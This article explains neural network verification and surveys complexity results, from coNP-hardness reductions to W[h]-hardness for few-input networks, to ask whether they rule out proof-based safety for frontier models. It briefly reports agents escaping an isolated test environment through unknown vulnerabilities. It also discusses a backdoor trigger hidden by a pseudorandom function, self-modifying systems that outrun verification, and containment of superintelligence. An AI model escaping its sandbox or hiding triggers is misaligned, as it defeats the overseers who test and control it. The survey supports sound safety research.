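# Whether complexity lower bounds rule out verification-based assurance for frontier AI models

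## Verification, certificates and complexity classes

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about what a neural network does on every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries, which leaves out most of the set. Researchers want such proofs for networks used in cars and medical diagnosis, and some also want them for the largest AI models.

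Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much computing they demand, and most of its theorems that bear on verifying AI models are discouraging. Even for simple networks, verification in general belongs to a class of problems that few researchers expect can be solved efficiently. Some researchers conclude that safety proofs for the largest models are permanently out of reach. Others reply that the theorems concern the worst possible network and the most demanding claim about it. Because they disagree about what the theorems cover, the definitions need some care.

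### Networks and verification queries

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network as a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually the ReLU, max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which together are the network's parameters.

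Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

For the input (0.7, 0.2), the first ReLU gives 0.5, the second gives 0, and the output is 0.5. Trying a few more inputs shows that the network computes the distance between its two inputs.

Bollig gives an example of a network with three ReLUs and weights of 1, 0 and −1 that returns exactly the larger of two inputs. Hardly any other network is this easy to read. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It seems to approximate the larger input, but a reader cannot see from the weights how much its output differs from that value for other inputs.

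A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on outputs. The answer is yes if every allowed input gives an output that meets the condition. The allowed inputs and the condition together form the specification. The claim that all allowed inputs pass is universal, unlike a claim about one input or most inputs. For the two-ReLU network, a query might allow all inputs between 0 and 1 and require *y* to be at most 1. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example for an image classifier: the allowed inputs are all images within a small distance of one given image, and the condition is that the correct label scores higher than every other.

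Many authors pose the query the other way round and ask whether a bad input exists. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), for instance, uses the output condition to describe the unwanted behaviour, and the verifier searches for an input that produces it. This is the same question with yes and no exchanged. When the query is the universal claim, yes means that the network is safe and no means that a bad input exists. The difference matters later because the complexity classes NP and coNP differ in exactly this respect.

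### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a verification query and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A sound verifier never returns "holds" for an unsafe network. A complete verifier always returns the correct "holds" or "violated", given enough time. Definitions differ slightly on false alarms, which are reports of violations that do not exist. Liu and colleagues treat a false alarm as a failure of completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats it as a failure of soundness. Both definitions of soundness forbid a false "holds", the error that matters most for safety.

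The two-ReLU network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Interval arithmetic, a method that takes little compute, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second ReLU, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The estimate is too wide because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as if both could reach 1 together, when one of them is always 0.

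Splitting the inputs into cases removes the error. Where *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which cannot exceed 1. Where *x*₁ is smaller, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which also cannot exceed 1. Branch and bound applies this idea systematically. It bounds the output, splits the undecided cases and repeats on each part. The two methods return the following results for three possible claims about the network.

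| Claim, for inputs between 0 and 1 | Interval arithmetic | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|
| *y* ≤ 2 | holds | holds |
| *y* ≤ 1 | unknown | holds |
| *y* ≤ 0.9 | unknown | violated, at (1, 0) |

Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains the true range, so if the computed range meets the condition, the true range does too. If the computed range fails the condition, the true range may still meet it, and the verifier has to return "unknown".

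The incomplete method takes little more computation than running the network, whereas splitting into cases can take far more. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its sum through) or off (it gives 0), so a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, and at 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools examine only a small part of them. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that complete verifiers often run a fast incomplete method inside the search to discard branches early.

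A wrong answer from a verification tool can do real damage, whereas an "unknown" wastes the user's time, and the field's annual competition scores tools accordingly. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one error cancels fifteen correct results.

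A program that implements a sound verification algorithm can still give wrong answers, and one reason is rounding. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues point out, while the network itself runs in finite precision. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a trial of seven software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with 15 minutes for each. Most runs ended without a definite answer, and 3% of all verdicts were incorrect. One tool, PeSCo, gave 59 definite answers, and in 10 of them it classified unsafe code as safe.

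### Why a counterexample is short

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input. For a verification query, that length is the number of digits needed to write down every parameter and the specification. An algorithm counts as efficient if it never takes more steps on inputs of length *n* than some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. This definition of efficiency is only a rough guide to what is practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that an algorithm taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps meets it, although nobody could ever run it.

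Some problems seem hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. An example is deciding whether some assignment of values to *n* true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking whether a given one works is quick. An assignment that works is a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check and that establishes a claim if it passes. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short, quickly checked certificates, and coNP is the class whose no answers have them. Deciding whether a formula is true under *every* assignment is in coNP, because a single falsifying assignment proves that the answer is no.

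Verification queries for ReLU networks are like that last question. The input (1, 0) is enough to refute the claim that *y* ≤ 0.9 for the two-ReLU network. A checker confirms that both numbers lie between 0 and 1, runs the network once, and finds that the output, 1, exceeds 0.9. A large network requires more arithmetic, but the checker still runs it only once.

This argument has a gap that early work overlooked. Inputs are real numbers, and a network's only bad inputs might take so many digits to write down that they would be useless as certificates. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified this gap in a proof by Katz and colleagues and closed it. Any bad input switches some ReLUs on and leaves the others off. Once that pattern is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant 0, so the whole network reduces to weighted sums. Finding a bad input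 with the same pattern is then a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that can be solved in polynomial time. By a standard theorem, a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the program, so if any bad input exists, a short one does. In the small example, the pattern "first on, second off" requires *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1 with *x*₁ − *x*₂ greater than 0.9, and (1, 0) is a solution.

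The competition uses this asymmetry. Its organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it to check the claim. A tool that returns "holds" does not have to supply comparable evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence would be as easy to check.

### Hardness, and what lies above coNP

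A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time program can translate any instance of any problem in the class into an instance of this one with the same answer. Up to that translation, the problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the class. A problem that is hard for a class and also belongs to it is complete for that class. Bollig explains that deciding whether a ReLU network has a bad input is NP-complete, and deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is coNP-complete. The hardness proof works by translating logical formulas into networks.

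Completeness means that every problem in coNP translates into a verification query. If every safe network had a short, quickly checked certificate of its safety, every problem in coNP would have such certificates too, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Whether they are the same is an open question, but most researchers believe they differ, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they do, some safe networks have no short, quickly checked certificate, whatever proof method is used.

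Particular safe networks can still have short proofs, such as the two-case argument above. Some claims about all cases also have certificates. For example, the claim that a number has no factor other than 1 up to some limit rules out many candidates, but the number's prime factorisation is enough to prove it, because that factorisation is unique and a program can check it quickly.

Hardness here means worst-case hardness. Complexity theorists measure an algorithm's running time at length *n* by the slowest input of that length. If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone in the field believes, then no efficient algorithm answers all verification queries correctly. This does not establish that any particular query is hard. The logical-formula problem is itself NP-complete, yet known algorithms solve large families of formulas quickly.

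Other kinds of network and other specifications can make verification harder. The resulting problems range from coNP through PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of time) and NEXPTIME (the counterpart of NP with exponential in place of polynomial time) to undecidable problems, which no algorithm can answer correctly on every input, even with unlimited time. Nobody has proved that coNP is larger than P, so the claim that coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm depends on a conjecture. No such conjecture is needed from NEXPTIME upwards, because NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

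### Assurance and frontier models

Assurance means grounds for relying on a system. These grounds can include proofs, test results, a record of past operation, limits on what the system can reach, and monitoring by people or other programs. An engineer who certifies a bridge or an aircraft normally combines several of these, and a proof about one component can support part of the case for safety. Assurance is verification-based when the case for safety rests on a proved universal claim about the system's behaviour.

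A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today these are large language models built on the transformer, a network design with operations that the two-ReLU network lacks. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish parameter counts. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters, compared with six weights in the two-ReLU network.

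Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be impractical for a model with a trillion parameters. At sixteen bits per parameter, such a model takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. An algorithm whose number of steps is quadratic in the model's size in bits would need more than 10²⁶ steps for a single query.

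## The argument that hardness rules out proof-based safety

For about ten years, authors have argued from theorems like these that nobody will ever prove an advanced AI system safe. They use different theorems and claim different amounts, but most of their reasoning fits into five premises. Together the premises make up the argument from hardness:

1. Assurance for a frontier model means proving that no allowed input leads the whole model to unsafe behaviour.
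2. Deciding claims of this kind is coNP-hard or worse.
3. Deciding them is therefore infeasible for the particular models that developers are building.
4. A cleverer prover does not help, because the proofs themselves are too long.
5. Nothing weaker than such a proof counts as assurance.

If all five hold, verification-based assurance for frontier models is impossible, and no other kind of assurance can take its place.

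Premise 1 defines the verification query as a universal claim about the whole model. Premise 2 places such queries in a complexity class. Premise 3 extends the argument to the models that developers actually train, which is necessary because worst-case hardness does not show that any particular query is hard. Premise 4 concerns a developer who has no general algorithm but sets mathematicians or an AI system to look for a proof about one model, and checks it with a simple program. Premise 5 excludes weaker evidence, such as a proof about one component or a bound on how often failures occur. Someone who rejects only premise 5 can agree that the full proof is out of reach and still think a model is well assured.

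Safety claims are usually expected to be universal because people will look for the exceptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by adversarial users. On this view, a benchmark score of 99.9% matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. However, the paper does not demand proof. It treats a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, so it supports the universal claim in premise 1 but not premise 5.

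### Yao's argument from tautologies

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, comes closest to stating the whole argument. It lists its assumptions openly. One of them, which is close to premise 1, is that a system counts as safe only if somebody has proved that it causes no catastrophic harm on any possible input.

Yao supports premise 5 with another assumption, that the damage an AI system could do grows without limit as its capability grows. Risk analysts use an F-N curve to set the highest acceptable frequency *F* for accidents that kill *N* people. A typical rule is *F* × *N*^α ≤ *k*, where *k* is a constant and α is at least 1. With α equal to 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Under such a rule, the acceptable probability of a catastrophe falls towards zero as the potential damage grows, and so does the acceptable rate of unsafe outputs.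 Tests always leave some failure rate that they cannot exclude, so they are no longer enough beyond some level of capability.

For premise 2, Yao translates tautologies into policies. A tautology is a logical formula that is true under every assignment, and recognising one is coNP-complete. A policy is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Given a formula with *m* variables, Yao builds a policy that reads an *m*-bit input as an assignment. The policy gives a safe output if the formula is true under that assignment and an unsafe output if it is false.

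With the formula "*a* or *b*", the policy is safe on the inputs 01, 10 and 11 and unsafe on 00. With "*a* or not *a*", it is safe on both inputs, 0 and 1. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology, so an efficient verifier for policies would also be an efficient test for tautologies.

Yao's proof assumes that the AI system can realise any true-or-false function on a set of *m* inputs, but a formula with *m* variables has 2^*m* possible inputs. This gap does not affect the conclusion, because the direct translation of formulas into ReLU networks that Bollig describes gives the same result without that assumption. Yao also defends relying on worst cases and claims that verification remains hard even if a small error rate is tolerated.

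A further theorem is meant to show that alignment training cannot make verification easy. Yao imagines a policy with a secret trigger built from a pseudorandom function, a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Yao argues that training that preserves the model's capability would have to break the cryptography to find and remove the trigger. In Yao's construction, the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so a handful of random tests would expose it. A workable version needs a trigger that fires on very few inputs, and it would show only that some models with a deliberately planted trigger stay hard to verify after such training.

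Verification is only one part of Yao's case. The paper starts from what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complex behaviour, yet making a learned system safe would take examples that cover every safety rule, and producing those examples would take the list of rules that nobody has. Yao then offers five "pillars of impossibility". Besides the hardness of checking, they are that:

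- safe policies fill zero volume in the space of possible parameters;
- data on rare disasters are unobtainable;
- the safety rules of the real world are too long for any feasible network to store;
- training for capability works against safety.

Yao concludes that developers have three options. They can limit their systems to a level of capability at which verification stays feasible. They can build highly capable systems and accept the risk, relying on testing and monitoring for statistical evidence of safety. Or they can look for new methods that do not verify behaviour against a specification, such as building constraints into a system's structure.

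The paper is inconsistent about how much this rules out. Yao calls the five pillars an airtight case for impossibility, but later writes that they describe the constraints on safety work and do not declare it impossible. The three-way choice fits the second statement better. If only a proof about behaviour counted as assurance, the new methods could not provide assurance without producing that proof.

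### Closing the infinite and the finite route

In another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims more broadly that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. In the terms used so far, no verifier for such systems is sound, complete and efficient at once.

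The argument divides all verifiers into two groups. The first group treats the system as a general program with an unlimited range of inputs. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out these verifiers because it implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. The second group relies on the fact that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a 2025 proposal of this kind by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to programs that are certain to halt.

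Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but gives two reasons why this is not enough. One is that the search can require too much computation. Chess is finite but has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to search. For rich enough specification languages, checking even a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

The other reason is that a system may rewrite its own code after the verifier has checked it, so a lasting guarantee has to cover every finite configuration that the system might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide which statements hold in all finite structures.

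The rest of the paper develops this second reason. Under the paper's conditions on how a system modifies itself, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next modification will preserve the system's safety. Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a second AI system as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to understand the first system needs verification just as much.

The argument is most persuasive for systems that keep changing after certification. A frontier model whose parameters stay fixed after release is a single finite structure, so the argument against verifying it depends on how much computation verification would take.

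Proof-carrying code does not count as a solution under Gumbau Mezquita's three requirements. The system must attach a proof of safety to each action before taking it. The check is fast and sound, but the scheme is incomplete because it blocks safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. Interval arithmetic is also incomplete, because it can return "unknown" for a safe network. Gumbau Mezquita adds that whether a particular deployed system ever violates its specification is an empirical question that cannot be settled by a general theorem.

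Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that no amount of computing power would remove, which would strengthen premise 4. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan considers records of single interactions, each containing an input, an output and a policy. The preprint's theorem is that, for a fixed formal theory and a large enough *n*, the theory cannot prove that any specific record both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*.

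Hasan infers that some compliant behaviour has no certificate. This does not follow, because the theory may be able to prove that a record is compliant and fail only to prove that it is highly complex. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal theory cannot prove complexity above a certain limit, but a record above that limit may still have a short proof of compliance. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof to each output, which runs against the argument from hardness.

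### A limit on one procedure for all programs

The dispute over what such theorems imply is older than these preprints. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) asked whether a program could check any other program for harm before letting it run. They supposed that such a checker exists and gave it a program that first runs some other program *T* and then executes a command that harms people. The harmful command is reached exactly when *T* halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

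This shows that no checker works for every program. To apply the result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program. They acknowledge that engineers prove properties of software, such as train scheduling systems, but reply that those techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change cannot operate under such restrictions, because it takes the state of the world as its input.

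The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* later published the paper, and many press reports presented it as a proof that safe AI is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a single procedure that judges all programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, it is easy to predict what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

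Engineers can also write code to be easier to verify, and researchers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification. CSER disputed the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs, answering that designers could build the machine not to. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but the programs people do carry out follow some logic. CSER conceded that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

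Even a particular program can be impossible to prove safe with current mathematics. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is true. So the reply that engineers care about particular programs works only if those programs are unlike this one. Pérez-Acle thinks that such cases are rare without an adversary. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction appeared to be "adversarial rather than typical", and the preprint states that its theorems do not make checking programs hopeless.

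Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, also a preprint, write that it is a misreading of undecidability to conclude that no particular program can be proved safe. Such a proof usually relies on a property of the program's state that is true at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out a violation, so no run, however long, can contain one.

Kang and Kim do not think that finiteness alone makes it easier to prove a system safe. A machine with *n* bits of memory can have as many as 2ⁿ states, so when *n* is in the billions, a proof has to avoid checking each state individually. They recommend designing a system so that a proof of its safety exists before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

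The containment paper is about undecidability, while the argument from hardness is mostly about how much computation verification takes. Both sides accept that a complete verifier would eventually reach the right answer for a fixed ReLU network. CSER's distinction between all programs and particular ones still applies, but it can't be used to estimate how long a particular proof would take.

### Which premises are mathematics

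Only premise 2 is a theorem as stated. Researchers have proved versions of it for several kinds of network and specification, and the proofs do not depend on any view of what safety requires.

Premise 4 is partly mathematical. If NP and coNP differ, as conjectured, every proof system leaves some safe networks without a short safety proof. Whether a given frontier model is one of those networks is a separate question. If the model is safe and the proof system can prove it, a shortest proof exists, but we cannot infer its length from the conjecture.

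Premise 3 is a claim about engineering, despite the word "therefore". Complexity classes describe infinite families of problems, so membership of one cannot make a single query hard. For one fixed model and one fixed specification, the right answer is either "holds" or "violated", and a trivial program can print it immediately. Premise 3 is a forecast that developers, with the methods, hardware and training techniques available to them, will not be able to find out which answer is right.

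Premises 1 and 5 are claims about what assurance is, and a complexity theorem cannot establish them. Yao argues for them from the size of the possible damage. Kang and Kim make premise 5 part of their definition of assurance, by which a statement is assured when a formal derivation of it is available, and assurance has no degrees. Their example is OpenAI's isolated test environment of July 2026, which agents escaped by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities even though OpenAI had tested and validated it. By Kang and Kim's definition, the tests had assured nothing beyond the cases they covered. Kang and Kim agree with Yao that only a proof can provide assurance, and with CSER that a particular system can have one.

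## What the hardness theorems prove about feedforward networks

Premise 2 of the argument from hardness is that deciding universal claims about a network is coNP-hard or worse. Researchers have proved this repeatedly for feedforward networks, which pass an input through their layers once and in order. Each new proof has usually covered a more restricted kind of network, which makes the result stronger, because a problem with a hard special case is itself hard. All the proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into a network and a claim about it.

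### A formula turned into a network

Soltanalian (2026) designed the translation for a theorem about random noise in a network's weights (*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*), but it also works without the noise. The translation starts from a 3SAT formula, a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", as in "*a* or *b* or not *c*", where a literal is a variable or its negation.

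Each variable becomes an input *x* between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value *x* if it is the plain variable and 1 − *x* if it is the negation. Each clause then gets four ReLUs:

- one for each literal, ReLU(literal − 1/2), which enters the output with weight 2/3;
- one for the clause as a whole, ReLU(mean of the three literals − 1/3), which enters with weight −1.

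The network's output is the sum over all clauses. For the single clause "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃", it works out as follows.

| Input | Literal ReLUs | Their weighted sum | Clause ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

Each clause adds 1/3 to the output if it is true and 0 if it is false. A true clause adds 1/3 however many of its literals are true, because the clause ReLU subtracts whatever the extra true literals add. So if an assignment makes *k* of a formula's *m* clauses false, the output is (*m* − *k*)/3. Among inputs made only of zeros and ones, the largest output is (*m* − *u*)/3, where *u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment makes false.

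A verifier also has to deal with the fractions between 0 and 1, and the last row of the table suggests that they do not help. To see why, let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. After weighting, a literal ReLU contributes (literal − δ)/3, which is 0 when the literal is below 1/2, because the literal then equals δ. Adding the clause ReLU makes the clause's total output min(m, 1/3) − d, where m is the mean of its literals and d is the mean of its three δs.

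Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output of any clause. If a clause is true after rounding, its output is 1/3, the most it can ever be. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals equalled its δ beforehand, so its output was at most 0 and is now exactly 0. The maximum over the whole cube is therefore (*m* − *u*)/3.

In this technical report, Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. That is a reason for some caution about the longer theorem on noise. The step above is easy to check by hand, and Soltanalian also tested it on 18 random formulas with up to 47 clauses. A separate optimisation program found the same maxima to within 10⁻¹⁴.

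A complete example is the formula made up of all eight clauses that use each of the three variables once, plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false. For instance, (0, 0, 0) fails only "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃". The formula is therefore unsatisfiable with *u* = 1, and its network of 32 ReLUs has a maximum output of 7/3, or about 2.33. If a second copy of one of the other seven clauses replaces "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃", all eight clauses are true at (0, 0, 0), and the maximum rises to 8/3, or about 2.67.

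The claim that the output is at most 2.5 is false for the altered network, and a single run on the input (0, 0, 0) proves it. The claim is true for the original network, but proving it amounts to proving that no assignment satisfies all eight clauses, which takes eight checks with three variables. In general, the claim that the output never exceeds (*m* − 1/2)/3 is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and writing down the network takes little longer than writing down the formula. Recognising unsatisfiable formulas is coNP-complete, so deciding claims of this kind is coNP-hard.

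The network has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), each ReLU has at most three inputs, and every weight lies between −1 and 1. Verification is therefore hard even without depth or extreme weights.

### From Reluplex to one hidden layer

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published the hardness proof that most later work builds on, together with Reluplex, their program for verifying ReLU networks. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) write in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that the proof applies to networks with one hidden layer, inputs from the unit cube, and more outputs than inputs. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proved hardness for networks with a single output, but those networks could have any number of hidden layers.

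Sälzer and Lange, who closed the gap about the length of counterexamples, also repaired the hardness part of the 2017 proof. They then found that the problem stays hard for simpler networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative number and one positive number.

These results let the person posing the query choose the set of allowed inputs, but Froese and colleagues showed that the difficulty does not depend on an awkward choice. For any fixed threshold *t* and any fixed set of allowed inputs that contains a ball, however small, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output of a network with one hidden layer and one output stays at or below *t* on that set.

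The proof uses the two-ReLU network that computes the distance between two inputs. It starts with a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, where each line has a positive or negative whole number as its weight. A cut splits the points into two groups, and its value is the total weight of the lines between the groups. Deciding whether any cut has a positive value is NP-complete. The proof turns the graph into a network with one input for each point. For each line, the network multiplies the line's weight by the distance between the inputs at its two ends, and it outputs the sum of these products.

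Suppose the points are A, B and C, and the weights are 2 for AB, −1 for BC and −3 for AC. Separating B from the others gives a cut of value 2 − 1 = 1, and the network outputs 1 on the input (0, 1, 0). If the weight of BC is −3 instead, the three possible cuts have values −1, −1 and −6, and the output never exceeds 0.

Allowing fractional inputs makes no difference here either. As a threshold moves from the smallest input value to the largest, it splits the points at each step into those above and those below, which is a cut. The network's output is the sum of the values of these cuts, each multiplied by the distance over which the threshold produces it. So if the output is positive, at least one cut has a positive value.

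Halving all the inputs of this network halves its output. So if any input gives a positive output, some input arbitrarily close to the origin does too, and suitable biases can shift the network so that the same holds around any other point. The size and position of the allowed set therefore don't affect worst-case hardness. In the worst case, a claim about a tiny neighbourhood of one image is as hard to decide as a claim about all images.

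Deciding whether a network of this kind never has a positive output is equivalent to deciding whether one zonotope, a shape made by adding up line segments, lies inside another. Froese and colleagues point out that Kulmburg and Althoff proved the geometric problem coNP-hard in 2021. Two separate lines of work therefore support the hardness result.

### Networks with few inputs

All these reductions need many inputs, one for each variable or each point of the graph. A network with few inputs is easier to verify because its n hidden ReLUs can produce far fewer than 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Each ReLU in the hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. With two inputs, the boundaries are straight lines, and 1,000 lines divide a plane into at most 500,501 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. The on-off pattern is fixed inside each region, so a linear program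 can find the network's maximum output there.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to deeper networks. For a network with *d* inputs and *h* hidden layers of at most *n* ReLUs each, the paper's algorithm lists all the regions and answers the query in time of about *n*^(*hd*) multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size. This is polynomial time when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed.

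The number of inputs, *d*, is in the exponent of the bound. One hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs gives a bound on the order of 10⁶ regions for two inputs and 10³⁰ for ten. In a better algorithm, *d* would affect only a separate factor, and the exponent of *n*, the number of ReLUs, would stay the same as inputs were added. In the 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues gave such an algorithm for a different problem, deciding whether a ReLU layer ever gives the same output for two different input vectors. It takes about (*d* + 1)^*d* steps, times a polynomial whose degree does not depend on *d*. They asked whether verification could be done the same way.

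The 2026 paper shows that the answer is no under standard conjectures. Deciding whether a network with one output is ever positive is W[*h*]-hard in the number of inputs, for every fixed number *h* ≥ 1 of hidden layers. W[*h*]-hardness is evidence against an algorithm of this better kind, just as NP-hardness is evidence against an efficient algorithm in general, and each extra hidden layer moves the problem up one class. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis also holds, which is the conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, then the exponent has to grow in proportion to *d*, so listing all the regions is close to the best possible method.

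For one hidden layer, the proof has to encode a large graph in a network with few inputs. It starts from the problem of choosing one vertex of each colour from a graph with *k* colours, so that an edge joins every two chosen vertices. The network has only *k* inputs, one per colour. Each vertex has a whole number, and setting an input to that number represents choosing the vertex.

One group of ReLUs adds 1 to the output for each input that equals the number assigned to a point of its colour. Another group adds 1 if the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers assigned to two points joined by a line. Froese and colleagues take the numbers from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum identifies the pair.

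For example, suppose the red points are numbered 1 and 2, the blue points are numbered 4 and 8, and the only line joins 2 and 4. The input (2, 4) gives 3, with 1 for the red point, 1 for the blue point and 1 because their sum, 6, belongs to the line. The input (1, 4) gives 2 because its sum, 5, belongs to no line. With *k* colours, the maximum is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 if the required points exist, and at least 1 lower if they do not. Adding points and lines to the graph adds ReLUs but no inputs.

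Given these results, exact verification could still be feasible for small controllers with two or three inputs and a few layers, but it is unlikely to be feasible for networks that take images or text, which have thousands of inputs or more.

### One input and four ReLUs per layer

A designer could also limit a network's width, the number of ReLUs in each hidden layer, and let the number of layers grow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard under this limit, even for networks with a single input. At width 1, such a network's output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, and verification takes polynomial time. At width 4, deciding whether the output is 0 for some input between 0 and 1 is NP-complete. Widths 2 and 3 remain open.

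The network has only one input, so the proof encodes a whole assignment in the digits of one number. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and the digit 3 for false. The assignment "*a* true, *b* false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16, and "both true" becomes 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. The network checks the clauses one at a time, going through the digits in turn for each clause, and keeps a second number that records which clauses have failed. For the formula "(*a* or not *b*) and (not *a* or *b*)", the input 5/16 satisfies both clauses and gives 0, while 7/16 fails the second clause and gives 3/4.

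Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid inputs, where the function can change gradually. With ordinary binary digits, the output would have to jump from 0 to 1 as the input passes 1/2, which a ReLU network cannot do because it computes a continuous function.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode any assignment, though, and a verifier has to consider them too. The digit-by-digit construction alone gives hardness at width 3, but only if inputs are restricted to the valid codes. To cover the whole interval, Bournez and colleagues add a small network that repeats one simple step *n* times, where *n* is the number of variables. Its result is 0 at each of the 2ⁿ valid codes and positive almost everywhere else, and the full network adds this result to the original construction's output. The sum is exactly 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2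 for every input between 0 and 1 if it is not.

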